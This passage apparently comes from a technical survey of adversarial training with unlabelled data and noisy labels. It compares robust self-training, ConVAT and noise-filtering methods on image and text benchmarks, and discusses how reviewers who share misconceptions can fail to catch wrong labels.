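$$\text{error under attack} \le \text{ordinary error} + \text{share of inputs on which the answer can change}.$$

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, examine an earlier network that was 87% accurate on ordinary photographs but 46% accurate under attack. The network misclassified 13% of the photographs without any attack, and attacks caused errors on a further 41%. Checking whether an attack changes the network's answer requires no label, so unlabelled images should help reduce the errors caused by attacks, which are the larger share.

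Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a method they call robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

Both teams compared pseudo-labels with real ones. Their attacks differed, so only rows for the same images are comparable.

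| Images | Labelled images | Additional images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 73,000 | none | 75.3% |
| | | 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 86.0% |
| | | 531,000 with real labels | 86.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4,000 | none | 32.5% |
| | | 32,000 without labels | 54.1% |
| | | 32,000 with real labels | 55.5% |

Using real labels for the additional images raised accuracy by only 0.4 and 1.4 points. When Uesato and colleagues deliberately increased the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 7% to 23%, accuracy under attack hardly changed. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than with labelled images alone. Without adversarial training, clean accuracy was much more sensitive, falling by about 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels.

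Both methods still need labelled data, though much less of it, because the pseudo-labels come from a classifier trained on real labels. Carmon and colleagues needed about 8,000 labelled photographs to match adversarial training on all 50,000. Both teams also used classifiers trained on labelled images to pick suitable pictures from a huge web collection. When Uesato and colleagues enlarged their selection from 200,000 to 500,000 images, it included more irrelevant ones, and accuracy under attack fell from 62.2% to 58.0%.

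More importantly, these experiments test only one of the two sources of error, wrong pseudo-labels for the original images. The methods still assume that the permitted changes never alter the correct answer, and they penalise the model whenever its answer changes. This assumption is reasonable for faint changes to a photograph. But if a synonym list wrongly paired "riveting" with "baffling", the same penalty would teach a model to give "a riveting ride" and "a baffling ride" the same label. Adding unlabelled reviews would only give the model more opportunities to learn this mistake.

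### Wrong labels and stability on text

Virtual adversarial training penalizes a model when a small change to a text changes its prediction, so it needs no label for the altered version. A model can't learn a task from this penalty alone, because one that classifies every review as positive never changes its prediction and is never penalized. It still needs labelled reviews to learn which answers are right. The method's small changes are unlikely to reverse a text's meaning, but they also cover few real word substitutions.

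Lee and colleagues used a version of this method, ConVAT, to train classifiers on data with wrong labels. ConVAT shifts the vector that summarises the whole text, just before the final layer, which takes about a fifth of the time needed to shift the word vectors. The table compares ConVAT with ordinary training of the same CNN. Label errors are "even" if they are spread equally over the other labels, and "uneven" if some wrong labels are more common than others.

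| Data | Possible labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | ConVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG's News) | 4 | 70%, even | 59.9% | 88.9% |
| | | 70%, uneven | 38.1% | 53.9% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 90%, even | 34.0% | 95.4% |
| | | 90%, uneven | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 45%, even | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| | | 50%, even | 49.7% | 51.2% |

An accuracy of 95.4% was possible with 90% noise because the correct label was still the most common one. When errors are spread evenly over 13 wrong topics, each wrong topic gets at most 7% of the labels, while the correct one keeps at least 10%. ConVAT can pick out the most common label among similar texts. It fails when a wrong label is as common as the correct one, as with the film reviews at 50% noise, or more common, as can happen when the errors are uneven.

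Wrong labels from an attack matter because they follow a pattern. If a synonym list treats "baffling" as a substitute for "riveting", most altered reviews containing "baffling" may have the label "positive", and nothing in the data shows that the label is wrong. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe, 2021) compares random errors with errors that depend on the text. When half the labels in a set of questions were changed at random, a CNN reached 77.6% accuracy, but it reached only 52.0% when the errors depended on words such as "how" and "what".

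ConVAT's results also come from ordinary test texts, not attacked ones. They show that a stability penalty helps with random annotation errors, but not that a model becomes robust after training on adversarial examples with wrong labels.

### Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People relabel the altered texts | Several judgements per text, repeated after each attack | Borderline texts, and obstinate errors that the attack never reported |
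| Stricter limits on changes | Far fewer training examples | Mislabelled originals, and valid examples lost |
| Filtering by training loss | A little more computation | Patterned errors, and hard but correct examples lost |
| Soft labels | Training a second model | Mistakes of the model that supplies the labels |
| Labels from a language model | At least one query per text | Mistakes that it shares with the classifier |

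Human relabelling addresses both sources of error. On IMDB, A2T adds up to 4,000 adversarial examples in each of three rounds, so collecting three judgements per example would take up to 36,000 judgements. In the illustration with 1,000 rewrites, people would need to check only the 95 successes. If they were right 95% of the time, they would reduce the share of wrong labels from 50% to 5%. But they would miss the obstinate errors, the 2.5 texts whose label changed while the model kept its answer, which are among the 905 rewrites that the attack recorded as failures. To find those, people would also have to check the failures or deliberately edit texts to change their labels.

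Filtering can be automatic. Garg and colleagues make use of the fact that a network usually learns correct labels before it memorises wrong ones. Early in training, the losses therefore form two clusters, and the method estimates the probability that a label is correct from its loss $\ell$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \ell) = \frac{\lambda_c\, p(\ell \mid \text{correct})}{\lambda_c\, p(\ell \mid \text{correct}) + \lambda_n\, p(\ell \mid \text{wrong})},$$

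where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_n$ are the estimated shares of correct and wrong labels. If 70% are correct and a certain loss is six times as likely with a wrong label, the probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 6) = 0.28. The classifier then gives that text less weight, or none. With 30% random errors in the set of questions, this raised an LSTM's best accuracy from 83.4% to 88.8%. By the end of training, the ordinary network had lost 19 points and the filtered one less than half a point.

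The method suits original texts better than altered ones. An attack picks texts with a high loss, so the filter would mistake correctly labelled adversarial examples for mislabelled ones and discard them, even though adversarial training needs them. Garg and colleagues themselves say that mislabelled texts are difficult to tell apart from unusual texts that are hard to learn.

Jindal and colleagues add a layer that learns how annotators confuse the labels, and remove it after training. With 40% of the film-review labels flipped, the layer raised accuracy from 64.0% to 77.4%. It assumes that errors depend only on the correct label, not the text, which is unlikely to be true of an attack. Such methods may also be less useful for pretrained models. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) found that existing methods did not always improve BERT and sometimes made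 it worse.

If the model that supplies a soft label makes the same mistake as the model under attack, the label will be wrong in the same way. Training the two models separately makes this less likely, because many adversarial examples fool only one of them.

A language model can label thousands of texts quickly, and in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of meaning were close to human ratings. But synonym attacks fool large language models too, and a model that shares the classifier's weaknesses will approve the labels that most need correcting. To check for this, people could relabel a random sample of the successful attacks and measure the language model's error rate on those, because its accuracy on ordinary texts could be much higher.

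Most of this work treats wrong labels and altered inputs separately. *DINA* (2025) combines defences against both, including deliberately corrupted labels. It says that such combinations are scarce in NLP and that researchers have hardly explored how wrong labels interact with adversarial training. One method it mentions, DivideMix, separates suspicious labels from trustworthy ones and treats the texts with suspicious labels as unlabelled. This keeps the text and discards the doubtful label, but a stability penalty on those texts would again assume that the alterations are harmless.

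### When reviewers can't tell the right answer

All these remedies eventually rely on someone who can recognise the correct label. That is reasonable to expect for film reviews, but harder for a political claim that needs research or a borderline injury in Redwood's stories. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* cites work in which human raters disagreed strongly about some altered texts, so a change meant to fool a model can also confuse people.

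Adding reviewers makes labels more accurate if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But if they all share a misconception, fifty reviewers are no more accurate than one. An attacker who searches for persuasive false claims will tend to find these misconceptions, and reviewers will then approve the wrong labels almost unanimously. In such cases, agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that a label is correct, and training on those labels teaches the model to give the answer that reviewers find convincing.

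Some tasks avoid the problem because a rule determines the answer. In Howe and colleagues' password task, for example, a program can compute the correct label, so no reviewer has to judge the altered text, however confusing it looks. For claims about the world, a developer could start with questions whose answers experts have established and allow only changes that clearly don't affect those answers. The training set would then cover fewer kinds of attack, because the developer would have to leave out any change that might affect the answer.
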